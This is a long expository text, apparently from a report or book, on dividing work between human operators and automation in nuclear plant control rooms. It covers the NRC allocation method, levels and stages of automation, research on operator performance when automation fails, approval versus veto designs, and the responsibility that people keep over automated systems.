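People and machines can both sort objects by size well at low speed, so a designer can choose between them on other grounds. In 1983, neither was good at weighing many competing values against each other. The Fitts list would treat these two cases alike because people and machines perform about equally in each. The cases are in opposite corners of the chart, and the second calls for a different design.

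Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes, because each rating combines too many factors to measure. The ratings come from a small panel that includes a design engineer and a human factors specialist. An experienced engineering psychologist or equivalent chairs the panel, which answers a series of questions about each function.

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Do hazards, the speed required, the law or a safety policy make automation mandatory? | Automate if feasible; otherwise redesign |
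| Do the law, a labour agreement, the need for people to keep overall control, or the limits of technology make human performance mandatory? | Give it to people if feasible; otherwise redesign |
| Is the function too large or too varied to judge as a whole? | Split it and start again |
| Would a machine clearly do it better? | Automate |
| Would people clearly do it better? | Give it to people |
| Should a machine do some parts, such as sensing, and people others, such as deciding? | Divide it |
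| Do operators have time for work that would keep them informed or make the job more satisfying? | Give them the function, if it suits them |
| Would the automation chosen so far deprive operators of information they need? | Give some of the work back to them |
| Is the function still unallocated? | Decide by cost, consistency, available technology or preference |

The questions about spare time and lost information depart furthest from the Fitts list, because they can lead to people doing work that a machine would do just as well. Pulliam and colleagues reasoned that the crew is present and paid anyway, and that operators who take part in running the plant understand its condition better than those who only watch. They excluded work that is trivial, demeaning, boring or too difficult. This partly answers Jordan's objection, since the panel has to consider what the person's job will be like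 as well as whether a person or a machine would do the work better.

Few functions go entirely to people or entirely to machines. In the report's example of a ventilation system, thermostats control the fans and heating in normal operation, while operators set the thermostats for the season, recognise abnormal conditions and rearrange the dampers to contain radiation or control a fire. Even when the panel automates a whole function, it must specify what people can still see and override.

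### A lenient pass and a strict one

The panel spends only a few minutes on these questions for each function and accepts its best first judgement. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides. A plant may require several hundred such decisions in each design cycle, so debating each one at length would halt the project.

A stricter review follows. The panel now rejects a function unless it is reasonably certain that the allocation is good, that the equipment makes reasonable demands on people, and that the planned crew and training can meet them. It applies six tests:

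1. Can the operators sense, decide and act quickly and accurately enough?
2. Can they still do so when the panel takes account of fatigue, stress, noise, the length of shifts and relations with colleagues?
3. Is the balance between spending on equipment and spending on people acceptable?
4. Are the planned crew size, training, supervision and procedures adequate?
5. Will the operators have enough information, and enough to do, to keep an accurate picture of the plant in their minds?
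6. Will they find the job satisfying in the long run?

For most of the tests, the panel considers each function alone and then all the functions that operators must perform at the same time. The second check matters in an emergency, when an operator who can compare radiation readings and can control the cooling may not be able to do both while dozens of alarms sound. When a function fails a test, the designers may have to split it, change the equipment, allocate it differently or improve the training, and then try again.

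*The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, a short paper by Price and Pulliam about the same work, presents these tests as the main advance on earlier methods, which had ended with an untested proposal. The tests are a limited improvement, because both passes rely on the judgement of much the same kinds of specialists, who may miss the same problems. Pulliam and colleagues saw little alternative to this judgement early in a design, since there were almost no data on how fast and how accurately people perform mental work. Once a mock-up or prototype exists, designers can run trials with operators instead.

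### Three steps of the tube rupture

Stopping the chain reaction is the easiest function to allocate. It has to happen quickly and reliably, safety policy requires automation, and the technology exists, so the panel automates it at the first question. The panel then assigns people to check that the control rods have gone in and to trip the reactor by hand if they have not. That role is still important, since operators tripped the reactor in three of the historical ruptures. Pulliam and colleagues add that using an automatic safety system that operators cannot fully control in effect allocates the function to the people who designed the system or set the policy behind it.

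Deciding whether a tube has broken, row 3.1.3 of the table, takes longer to allocate. In this illustration, neither automation nor human performance is mandatory, so the panel has to compare the two. In the early 1980s, Price and Pulliam considered computers poor at diagnosing faults and unable to deal with the unexpected, so a panel then would have given the function to people. A panel today could not assume that computers are still so limited. It would need to test a particular diagnostic system on simulated ruptures, including some with a defective monitor or a misleading coincidence like the newly started equipment at Palo Verde.

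Without such trials, the panel could divide the function. A computer would check the monitors, confirm that samples were reaching them and store every earlier alarm, while the operators would weigh the evidence. Pulliam and colleagues recommend this kind of memory support because they consider the limits of human memory a major cause of overload and error. The stored alarms would also have supplied information missing at Palo Verde, where the flowchart used only current readings. In the strict pass, the panel would have to ask whether the crew could weigh the evidence while also controlling the cooling.

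Isolating the leaking generator mostly means closing valves and redirecting feedwater according to a written procedure. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* suggests that automation could take over these steps during a rupture, leaving the operators free to make decisions. Both people and machines can close valves acceptably, and the operators are already busy enough that they don't need extra work to stay informed, so the allocation questions favour the machine. However, the machine could isolate the wrong generator and remove one that the plant needs for cooling. The panel could therefore have the operators confirm which generator is leaking before the machine isolates it. This intermediate level of automation would create a new task of checking and confirming.

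The answers differ even though all three functions belong to the same emergency. A general policy of "automate the emergency response" or "keep people in charge" would have led to the wrong answer for at least one of them.

### Scoring the ventilation system

Pulliam and colleagues also tried to measure how good an allocation is. They combined parts of real US designs into an imaginary plant, Grand Tower No. 2. Three human factors analysts, with help from a design engineer, then assessed five functions of its ventilation system. They used only the tests of performance, human limits and information (numbers 1, 2 and 5), because other methods can assess cost, training and job satisfaction better once a plant exists.

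The analysts rated each demand on the operators from 1 for low to 5 for extreme, and left out demands that did not arise. They then reversed the scale, so that a heavy demand got a low rating, and converted the average to a percentage. For example, three reversed ratings that add up to 7 out of a possible 15 give 47 percent. The analysts averaged the three tests to get each function's score, then multiplied it by a weight for the function's importance to safety. The table shows the results for three of the functions.

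| Function | Performance | Human limits | Information | Mean | Safety weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply filtered air at the required flow | 69 | 60 | 80 | 69.7 | 2 | 139.4 |
| Keep discharged air at 10 °C or warmer | 77 | 93 | 67 | 79.0 | 1 | 79.0 |
| Keep discharged air at 40 °C or cooler | 67 | 47 | 67 | 60.3 | 2 | 120.6 |

The upper temperature limit has the worst unweighted score of the three allocations, and it does worst on human limits. In its notes, the panel explains that high-temperature alarms would probably sound during other emergencies, when operators had more urgent work elsewhere in the control room.

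However, the weighted scores are misleading. The upper temperature limit has the worst allocation but scores well above the lower limit because it matters more to safety. The overall score for a plant is the mean of these weighted scores, so a plant with more safety-critical functions can score higher without being better designed. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights would correct this and give 67.8 for these three functions.

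The written notes are more informative than any of the numbers. For the air supply, the panel wanted more automation, because operators had to interpret too many alarms during an emergency shutdown. For the upper temperature limit, it wanted operators to intervene more often in normal operation, because they did not understand the system well enough. The panel could not have reached both recommendations from a single score for how automated the system was. The notes also record a dissent by the plant engineer, who thought the alarms were no more numerous than usual in the industry and did not confuse well-trained operators.

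Pulliam and colleagues recommended the score only as a supplement to written findings. They hoped that trained assessors would agree closely, with a reliability of 0.65 to 0.85 for the scores and 0.80 to 0.95 for the descriptions, but did not measure this. They had no scale for deciding when a poor allocation becomes dangerous, and did not consider the method ready for regulators to use.

### How much enjoyment is worth

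The last of the six tests is whether operators will be satisfied with their work, and at the final question in the allocation table, designers can use the crew's preferences to break a tie. Neither specifies how much performance a designer should give up to make a job more satisfying. In 1973, the economist Herbert Simon asked whether society should deliberately sacrifice some efficiency to make work rewarding.

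Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how people make this trade-off. In the first of two experiments, 200 online participants played a manager who had to assign projects to either an AI system or a human worker. They knew how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. The researchers then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing the human depends on

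*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + *b*₂ × (human enjoyment).

The ratio *b*₁/*b*₂ is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. It was 3.46, so if the human was 10 points less accurate than the AI, the project had to offer about 35 points of enjoyment for participants to be equally likely to choose either. Participants gave enjoyment more weight when the worker would dislike the project (3.01 points for each point of accuracy) than when the worker would like it (4.05).

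A second experiment, with 600 participants, varied the importance of the projects. The ratio rose from 2.96 for low stakes to 4.03 for medium and 6.11 for high stakes. People therefore gave enjoyment less weight as the stakes rose, but they still considered it.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, since companies may use such models to assign work. The stakes affected the models' choices much more than people's. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less, and 11 had ratios above 20, so accuracy decided almost every conflict. The models also differed widely, so an employer's choice of model could change which jobs its staff get to do.

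The projects were imaginary, and the participants bore no consequences. The experiment also treated accuracy and enjoyment as independent, which they may not be over years of work. Pulliam and colleagues argued that an operator who only monitors an automated system learns more slowly, pays less attention and performs worse in an emergency. If they are right, a design that gives up some performance for the operator's sake may recover part of it later. This gives designers of high-stakes systems a reason to care about the quality of the operator's job even if they do not value enjoyment itself.

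### Whether anyone uses these methods

The team behind the NRC method had earlier searched the research literature and the histories of recent US defence projects for examples of good practice. Defence regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design process, but Price and Pulliam report that they found no case in which designers had done so systematically across a whole system. They blamed the lack of a recognised method.

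The method Pulliam and colleagues proposed did not clearly solve the problem. According to Kovesdi, it shaped later guidance, including a 17-step procedure from the Electric Power Research Institute, but by 2022 there were still few published accounts of its use on a real plant. That may be because companies do not publish their design records, or because, as Pulliam and colleagues noted, US companies had practically stopped ordering nuclear plants by 1983. Still, Fuld's explanation fits the evidence at least as well as theirs. If designers inherit most allocations from earlier equipment, they will rarely use a better method for allocating functions from scratch.

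Research on the subject has continued regardless. For *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, the NRC reviewers looked for methods published after 1983. They searched three databases using 64 terms and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening the titles reduced these to 2,088, screening the abstracts to 638, and skimming the full texts to 164. The final set contained 123 sources, including some of the 44 the reviewers had added from reference lists.

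The review is less complete than it looks from these numbers, because the reviewers discarded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 items. They give "function allocation" as an example of a topic that large, and they relied on the reference lists to recover the relevant work this excluded. They also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a nuclear plant.

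Just over 39 percent of the 123 sources described purely qualitative methods, and almost 25 percent quantitative ones. Most of the others mixed the two. In one quantitative method, an algorithm first divides the work of assembling a device between a person and a robot, based on the demands of each task. If the person slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more work until the person recovers. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones, and the reviewers did not consider either kind better in general. They counted methods that researchers have proposed, so their figures do not show which methods designers use.

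Regulation may push designers to do more. Part 53 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations is a new licensing framework for commercial nuclear plants of any technology. The reviewers described it as a proposal in December 2025, but by March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had issued guidance for reviewing applications under it. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lists function allocation, under section 53.730(d), among the requirements for operating licences and for combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, and makes function allocation a primary focus of the human factors review.

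The corresponding list for construction permits and standard designs omits that section, although it requires applicants to describe the role of personnel. An applicant who first seeks only a construction permit could therefore choose much of the equipment, and so settle much of the allocation, before the full analysis is due. Pulliam and colleagues had warned against this order because an allocation is hard to change once it is built into hardware.

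Part 53 also widens the choice. The reviewers explain that applicants have to divide safety functions among people, automatic equipment, passive features such as natural circulation, and inherent characteristics such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the reactor gets hotter. The NRC guidance allows for plants with no licensed operators. The reviewers found that the qualitative methods, which are the most common, offer no clear way to handle this mixture. They propose testing possible allocations in simplified simulators, where large numbers of people without nuclear training can do the more routine tasks. Such experiments could begin to supply the data on human performance that Pulliam and colleagues lacked.

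## Choosing how far to automate each stage of a task

Suppose a computer isolates the leaking generator only after the operators confirm which one it is. The designers still have to decide how much of the diagnosis the computer does first, and what happens if nobody answers. The designers can describe the options on two scales, the level of automation and the stage. The level is how much of a piece of work the machine does without a person's approval or action. The stage is which part of the work the machine takes over, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

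### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale of automation levels in 1978, in a report on the remote control of undersea equipment. The table paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every option |
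| 3 | Shortens the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the operator |

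The levels differ from one another in several ways, so their numbers don't measure a single quantity. Up to level 4, the computer only gives advice, and the levels differ in how many alternatives the operator sees. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If a busy crew overlooks a message about isolating a generator, the valves stay open at level 5 and close at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator learns afterwards.

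In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added the four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In a tube rupture, the stages are collecting radiation readings and water levels, working out which generator is leaking, deciding to isolate it, and closing the valves. A plant could automate the collection completely and still leave the decision to the operators.

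Automating an early stage can still have serious effects, because it determines what people know. Inagaki describes an airliner whose engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the fire bell does not ring until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off. The designers judged that distracting the pilots at that moment would be worse than delaying the alarm. They may well be right, but the pilots cannot override the delay if they do not know about the fire.

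### Two designs for the same diagnosis

Suppose the engineers at a plant with four steam generators are comparing two diagnostic systems. Both collect the same readings, test the monitors and store earlier alarms, and neither can move a valve. They differ only in their level of automation at the analysis stage. Inagaki places a system that displays several possible diagnoses at level 2 or 3, and one that displays only the most likely diagnosis at level 4.

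| | Ranked list (level 3) | Single diagnosis (level 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Generator 2: 60 percent. No broken tube: 30 percent. Generator 3: 10 percent. Evidence beside each. | Generator 2 |
| What the operators do | Compare the explanations and choose one | Accept the answer, or look for evidence against it |
| If a monitor is defective | The uncertainty may be visible in the percentages | The operators have to suspect the problem themselves |
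| Time needed | More | Less |

Operators control the valves in both designs, but they make the diagnosis themselves when given a ranked list and check the system's diagnosis when given only one. A crew that already suspects some newly started equipment, as the crew at Palo Verde did, might find that cause on the ranked list and could test it against the alternatives.

The engineers could also extend the automation to later stages, so that the computer selects the isolation procedure and closes the valves after approval. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division in a flight simulation. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified a target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots tracked more accurately with partial or full automation than under manual control, but they responded more slowly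 to a monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation.

### When the automation fails

The usual worry about higher levels of automation is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people understand the situation less well and take longer to recover after automation has been in control. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. They compared five levels of automation: no help, advice, action with consent, action unless vetoed, and full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make decisions themselves.

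In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people took longer to decide after full automation than after working manually. They had noticed the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had passively received decisions instead of actively working them out. Intermediate levels of automation reduced this loss of understanding, which is why the experiment became a standard argument for them. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the levels, so full automation reduced understanding without making the job feel easier.

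In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others that also compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level, a later stage or both as a higher degree. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. A rank correlation of +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase. The table gives the average correlations. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

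| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the correlations for performance after the breakdown and for situation awareness were both −0.84. Onnasch and her colleagues called the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. They found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubted simple rules such as "medium automation is best".

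The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and routine performance was +0.68. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, for which the correlation was −0.90, and both came from the Berlin group to which two of the meta-analysis's four authors belonged. The finding has led to influential advice to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. That advice is plausible, since people tend to remember a decision better when they have worked it out themselves, but two experiments are weak support for a general design rule.

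Rank correlations also leave out the size of an effect. The correlation can be −1 whether an automated system slows crews' recovery by two seconds or by twenty minutes. A designer weighing faster routine work against slower recovery needs to know the actual times.

### Licensed crews in a realistic control room

Most of the participants in these experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead studied licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant behind it. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The expected effects on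 workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

The two researchers had been sceptical of scales of automation levels for some time. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they listed simulator studies of automation going back to 1997, under the subtitle "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether such scales predict performance well enough to guide the design of complex systems.

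Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the computerised procedure kept working in the simulator, where the failure was a valve that did not close. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step or suddenly stops. A working aid could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid could help more.

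Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important each plant parameter was. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each point in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

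The objection about the valve seems to defeat the claim that the study refutes the lumberjack effect, but it does less to support using the effect as a guide for control rooms. Only one of the nine experiments in the meta-analysis that measured recovery appears to have tested professionals. They were air traffic controllers, and the experiment found no relationship between recovery and the degree of automation. The laboratory studies show that automation can leave novices worse prepared for its failure, while the control room study suggests that working automation need not leave trained crews worse prepared for a plant failure. Neither kind of study tested what a trained crew does when the diagnostic system names the wrong generator, which the system's designer needs to know.

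Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Students learn a simplified task in a few hours at most and may have little skill to rely on when the automation stops. Licensed operators know the plant, work in crews and train for failures. But they also handle far more information, so a wrong diagnosis could be harder for them to detect than a wrong turn in a navigation task. It is hard to know which of these factors matter until someone varies them separately.

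### Approval or veto

Designers of computerised procedures often have to choose between levels 5 and 6. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the NRC and its partners compared the two. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) gives a longer account. The 45 participants were students with no experience of running a plant. Each worked twice through 25 steps of a procedure for a loss of electrical power, once approving the computer's actions (level 5) and once with a limited time to veto them (level 6). The researchers told participants that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect, and it gave wrong answers on two of the steps.

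Participants responded in 7.31 seconds on average with the veto, compared with 8.76 seconds when they had to approve. They also rated time pressure higher with the veto, at 28 out of 100 compared with 19. Overall workload was slightly higher with the veto (25 against 22), but that difference could be due to chance. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left for a veto is demanding, so a higher level of automation does not necessarily make the work feel easier.

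The two accounts disagree on one result. Participants also had to watch a group of gauges, and on average they noticed changes about two and a half seconds sooner with the veto. Schreck and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, while Watkins and colleagues do not.

The experiment mainly concerns the routine half of the trade-off, because the researchers measured how quickly participants completed the procedure. A participant who quickly accepted one of the computer's two wrong answers would have scored well. A follow-up experiment with 31 students counted wrong approvals, but every participant worked at the approval level, so it cannot show whether giving them a veto instead would have let more errors through.

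A similar choice arises with AI agents that carry out scientific research. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) suggest delegating routine, reversible actions widely and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to undo. In one system they describe, agents may move between stages alone, but a researcher decides at designated checkpoints whether they continue. They add that approval is only a formality unless the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and refuse. The paper offers a framework and does not experimentally compare agents with and without approval, but this condition is a useful test of any level 5 design. For example, an operator who has four seconds to approve the isolation of a generator and cannot see the radiation readings has less control than level 5 suggests.

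### Changing the allocation during operation

The best level of automation may change during a task, as in Inagaki's example of an airliner. Pilots usually control both course and altitude during take-off, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one or both back for the descent, so any fixed allocation would be wrong for part of the flight.

In adaptive allocation, the division of work changes according to criteria meant to protect performance or keep the workload manageable. Inagaki distinguishes this from changes that happen for other reasons. In his example, strong winds force pilots to land on a runway that lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so they have to fly a difficult approach over mountains by hand, under time pressure. This change is not adaptive allocation because it was not made to help the pilots, and it came at a bad time for them.

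A designer has to choose what will trigger a change. The table applies the main options to a tube rupture.

| Trigger | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An event | When safety injection starts, the computer takes over routine checks | The designers may not have foreseen the event, or the crew may not need the help |
| The crew's performance | A step is overdue, so the computer takes it over | The help comes late, and a slow crew may simply be careful |
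| Bodily signals | Heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signals may have other causes |
| A forecast | A model predicts too much work in the next five minutes | The model may not fit this crew or this accident |

Bodily signals are hard to use for adjusting automation, as the approval and veto experiment shows. Watkins and colleagues recorded brain activity and heart rhythm and asked participants about their workload. When participants watched an instrument for changes, two bands of brain activity suggested a lower workload than in other tasks, but a third suggested the highest. Participants rated this task the most demanding when they had to approve actions and the least demanding when they could veto them. Speech, posture and movement can also affect such recordings. An adaptive system that relied on one signal could therefore take work away from an operator when a system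 using another signal would add more.

Designers must also decide who can trigger the change. Operators who control it are less likely to be surprised, but they have to notice that they need help and find time to ask for it, possibly when they are busiest. Software from NASA's Johnson Space Center eases this problem by letting people set each step of a procedure in advance to manual, automatic with consent, or automatic as soon as its conditions are met. They can change a setting until the step begins, within the limits of the flight rules and the available instruments.

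A computer that triggers the change can help an operator who is too overloaded to request it. But it may hand work back to someone who is not ready, or change the allocation without the operator noticing. The operator may then wait for the computer to close a valve that must now be closed by hand, which is a form of mode confusion. As a compromise, the computer can propose the change and the operator can accept it. This applies a level of automation to the allocation decision itself, and it has the same weakness as any other approval when time is short. Inagaki notes that letting the computer change the allocation on its own may conflict with the principle that people should have the final say, and argues that only models, simulations and experiments can settle when it is justified.

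### How much agreement in the literature proves

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff, found strong agreement on these questions. Of its 123 sources, 111 discussed ways to keep people in the loop, and all 111 favoured dynamic allocations over fixed ones. Most recommended that people control the changes. The literature also overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, which the review identified with levels 5 and 6.

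This is weaker evidence than 111 independent tests would be. Most of the qualitative frameworks in the review derive from the 1978 scale of levels or the 2000 model of stages, so many of the sources share the same assumptions. The reviewers also counted recommendations without estimating the size of the benefits. Onnasch and her colleagues, who did pool experimental results, found no clear optimum in the middle. The review's discussion omits Jamieson and Skraaning's contrary results.

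The gaps in the reviewers' search also matter because they affected research on levels of automation and on driving, where many people have used partial automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the driving literature as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation led to unsuitable levels of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

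In an earlier NRC report, *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) were more cautious about changing allocation. They reported that it seemed to improve performance and to help operators recognise and recover from failures, but called the research limited. They also found the NRC's guidance insufficient for reviewing the triggers for a change or the configurations a system switches between. Broad agreement that allocation should change gives designers limited help in deciding when to change it.

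Even the recommended levels are ambiguous. The reviewers say that at level 6 the computer acts, informs the operator and then allows a certain time to intervene. On Sheridan's scale, the computer allows time for a veto before it acts. The difference is small for a fan that the operator can switch off again, but large for a relief valve that releases radioactive steam.

The agreement makes approval or a veto a sensible starting point for a design, but it cannot show that either is best for a particular task. Some plants may also have little choice. According to ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new nuclear plants may do little by hand in routine operation and instead monitor, diagnose and manage exceptions. Researchers are still developing the scales, for example in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small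 Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026).

### A procedure for choosing a level

Designers can work through the following steps separately for each stage of a function.

1. Compare the time available with the time that operators need to inspect the evidence and decide, measured in a simulator during a busy emergency. If there is too little time, neither approval nor a veto gives them real control. Automate the action, or change the equipment to allow more time.
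2. Ask whether operators could notice a wrong action and undo it before it did harm. If so, a veto or a report afterwards may be enough. If not, and there is time, require approval.
3. Test how often the automation is right, in difficult cases as well as routine ones.
4. Estimate the cost of failure at each level, both when the automation is right and when it is wrong, and choose the level with the lowest expected cost.
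5. Test the choice with trained crews while the automation itself fails, and start again if they cannot recover in time.

The third and fourth steps need some arithmetic. Suppose that simulator trials of the two diagnostic systems gave these hypothetical rates of failure to identify the leaking generator in time:

| | Ranked list | Single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's leading diagnosis is right | 4% | 1% |
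| The computer's leading diagnosis is wrong | 20% | 50% |

If the computer is right 90 percent of the time, crews with the ranked list fail in 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percent of ruptures, and crews with the single diagnosis fail in 5.9 percent. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the figures are about 4.2 and 1.5 percent. The single diagnosis is better when the computer is right more than about 91 percent of the time. This assumes that crews check a reliable computer as carefully as an unreliable one. If they become complacent, they will fail in more than 50 percent of the cases where the single diagnosis is wrong, and the computer will have to be right more often for the single diagnosis to be the better choice.

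The steps lead to different levels of automation within one emergency. The reactor trip leaves no time for approval, so it belongs at level 7, with an immediate report to the operators. The crew at Ginna took 15 minutes to isolate a generator, so half a minute spent inspecting the evidence would add little delay, while isolating the wrong generator could impair cooling. Level 5 therefore suits that action. The computer could at first present its diagnosis as a ranked list, then give a single answer if trials with failed monitors showed that it was reliable enough.

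## Giving each person the authority and information their responsibility needs

A computer might rank the possible diagnoses and close the valves once the crew confirms which generator is leaking. The crew would still have to instruct the computer, watch whether the valves close, take over if one sticks, and resolve any conflict between the ranking and the radiation readings. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, in *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), call the original functions "taskwork" and the coordination between people and machines "teamwork". Dividing the taskwork creates the teamwork, and the later pass of task analysis has to cover it.

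### Why the rest of the work does not stay the same

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued against the idea that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. ("MABA-MABA" is a nickname for the Fitts list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) Such a list treats work as separate pieces. But people who get a new machine have to learn how it behaves, monitor it and interpret its displays, and they adjust how they do their other tasks to fit. The machine therefore gives people new strengths and weaknesses that the designers' list did not include. Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should spend less effort on deciding who does what and more on how people and machines will work together.

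Automation can also remove information, as the pressuriser controller did when it masked a small leak. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on research at Georgia Tech, Johnson explains that people often learn something useful as a by-product of a task, and may have to do extra work to learn it once a machine takes over.

Automation can still save work if the new tasks take less time than the old ones. Dekker and Woods's paper does not estimate how much coordination a particular design will need.

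An office job gives a rough idea of what the new work might look like. *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) used language models to redesign UK civil service jobs from job adverts. A revised version of the study describes one post in detail, that of a human resources official in a team that analyses workforce data. The model classed the official's regular reporting, which the researchers estimated at 11.25 hours of a 37-hour week, as work AI could take over. It then proposed 11 hours of new work for the official.

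| Added work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Check AI-generated reports before release | 3 |
| Approve, by name, the release of sensitive figures | 2 |
| Explain anomalies that the automated reporting flags | 2 |
| Coach colleagues in reading and questioning the dashboards | 2 |
| Spend more time presenting findings to senior leaders | 2 |

The first three items, seven hours in all, deal with what the automation produces, so supervising it would use up about 60 percent of the time it saved. In the 80 teams the researchers redesigned in this way, 39 percent of the 541 additions involved checking automated output or handling cases the automation could not resolve.

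These figures describe a proposed redesign that no department carried out. The model also filled whatever time the automation had freed, so the hours are better evidence of what kind of work appears than of how much of it is necessary. Even checking the reports may not remain a job for people. A second model, asked how much of each task AI could do, scored checking the reports at 0.6 out of 1, the same as writing them.

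Approving the release of sensitive figures needs more care than the other added duties. The official would spend two hours a week vouching for pay and diversity statistics compiled by a machine. To do this properly, the official needs access to the underlying data and the power to hold back a release.

### Answerable for what only the machine controls

The main fault to look for in an allocation is making a person responsible for a result that only the machine has the authority or information to control. Suppose a shift supervisor is responsible for isolating the right generator. If the computer closes the valves and locks out the manual switches, the supervisor lacks authority. A supervisor who can refuse approval still lacks information if the screen shows only "Generator 2". Either gap makes the responsibility unfair and also creates a danger, because the plant relies on a check that the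 supervisor cannot make.

Designers can check for this fault by writing down, for each function, who performs it, who has the authority to start or stop it, who is responsible for the result, and what that person can see. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) proposes marking the first three separately in a task model. It also applies this distinction to the ten levels of automation and finds that authority and responsibility do not pass steadily from person to machine as the level rises.

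Bouzekri and colleagues assign responsibility to the computer in their analysis when it acts because nobody vetoed it. But a computer cannot be held accountable, so "computer" here has to stand for a designer, a supplier or the manager who chose the system. The paper accepts that designers may be responsible for what automation does. If the plant doesn't record which of these people is responsible, investigators will probably start with the operator who did not press the veto button.

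The fault is harder to see when the machine decides whether to involve a person. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) uses software companies' product material to classify AI systems for customer support. In some, a person has to approve every reply. In others, the AI handles cases alone and passes one to a person when it is uncertain. With the second kind, a reply that is wrong but confident never reaches the person who is supposed to catch mistakes. It is reasonable to hold that person responsible for the cases they receive, but whoever set the threshold for passing cases on should be responsible for the rest.

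### Five requirements, and four ways to fly an approach

Feigh and Pritchett reviewed the literature and derived five requirements for an allocation. In the list, an "agent" is a person or a machine.

1. Each agent can perform every function allocated to it.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together, including the teamwork.
3. The agents can make the allocation work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
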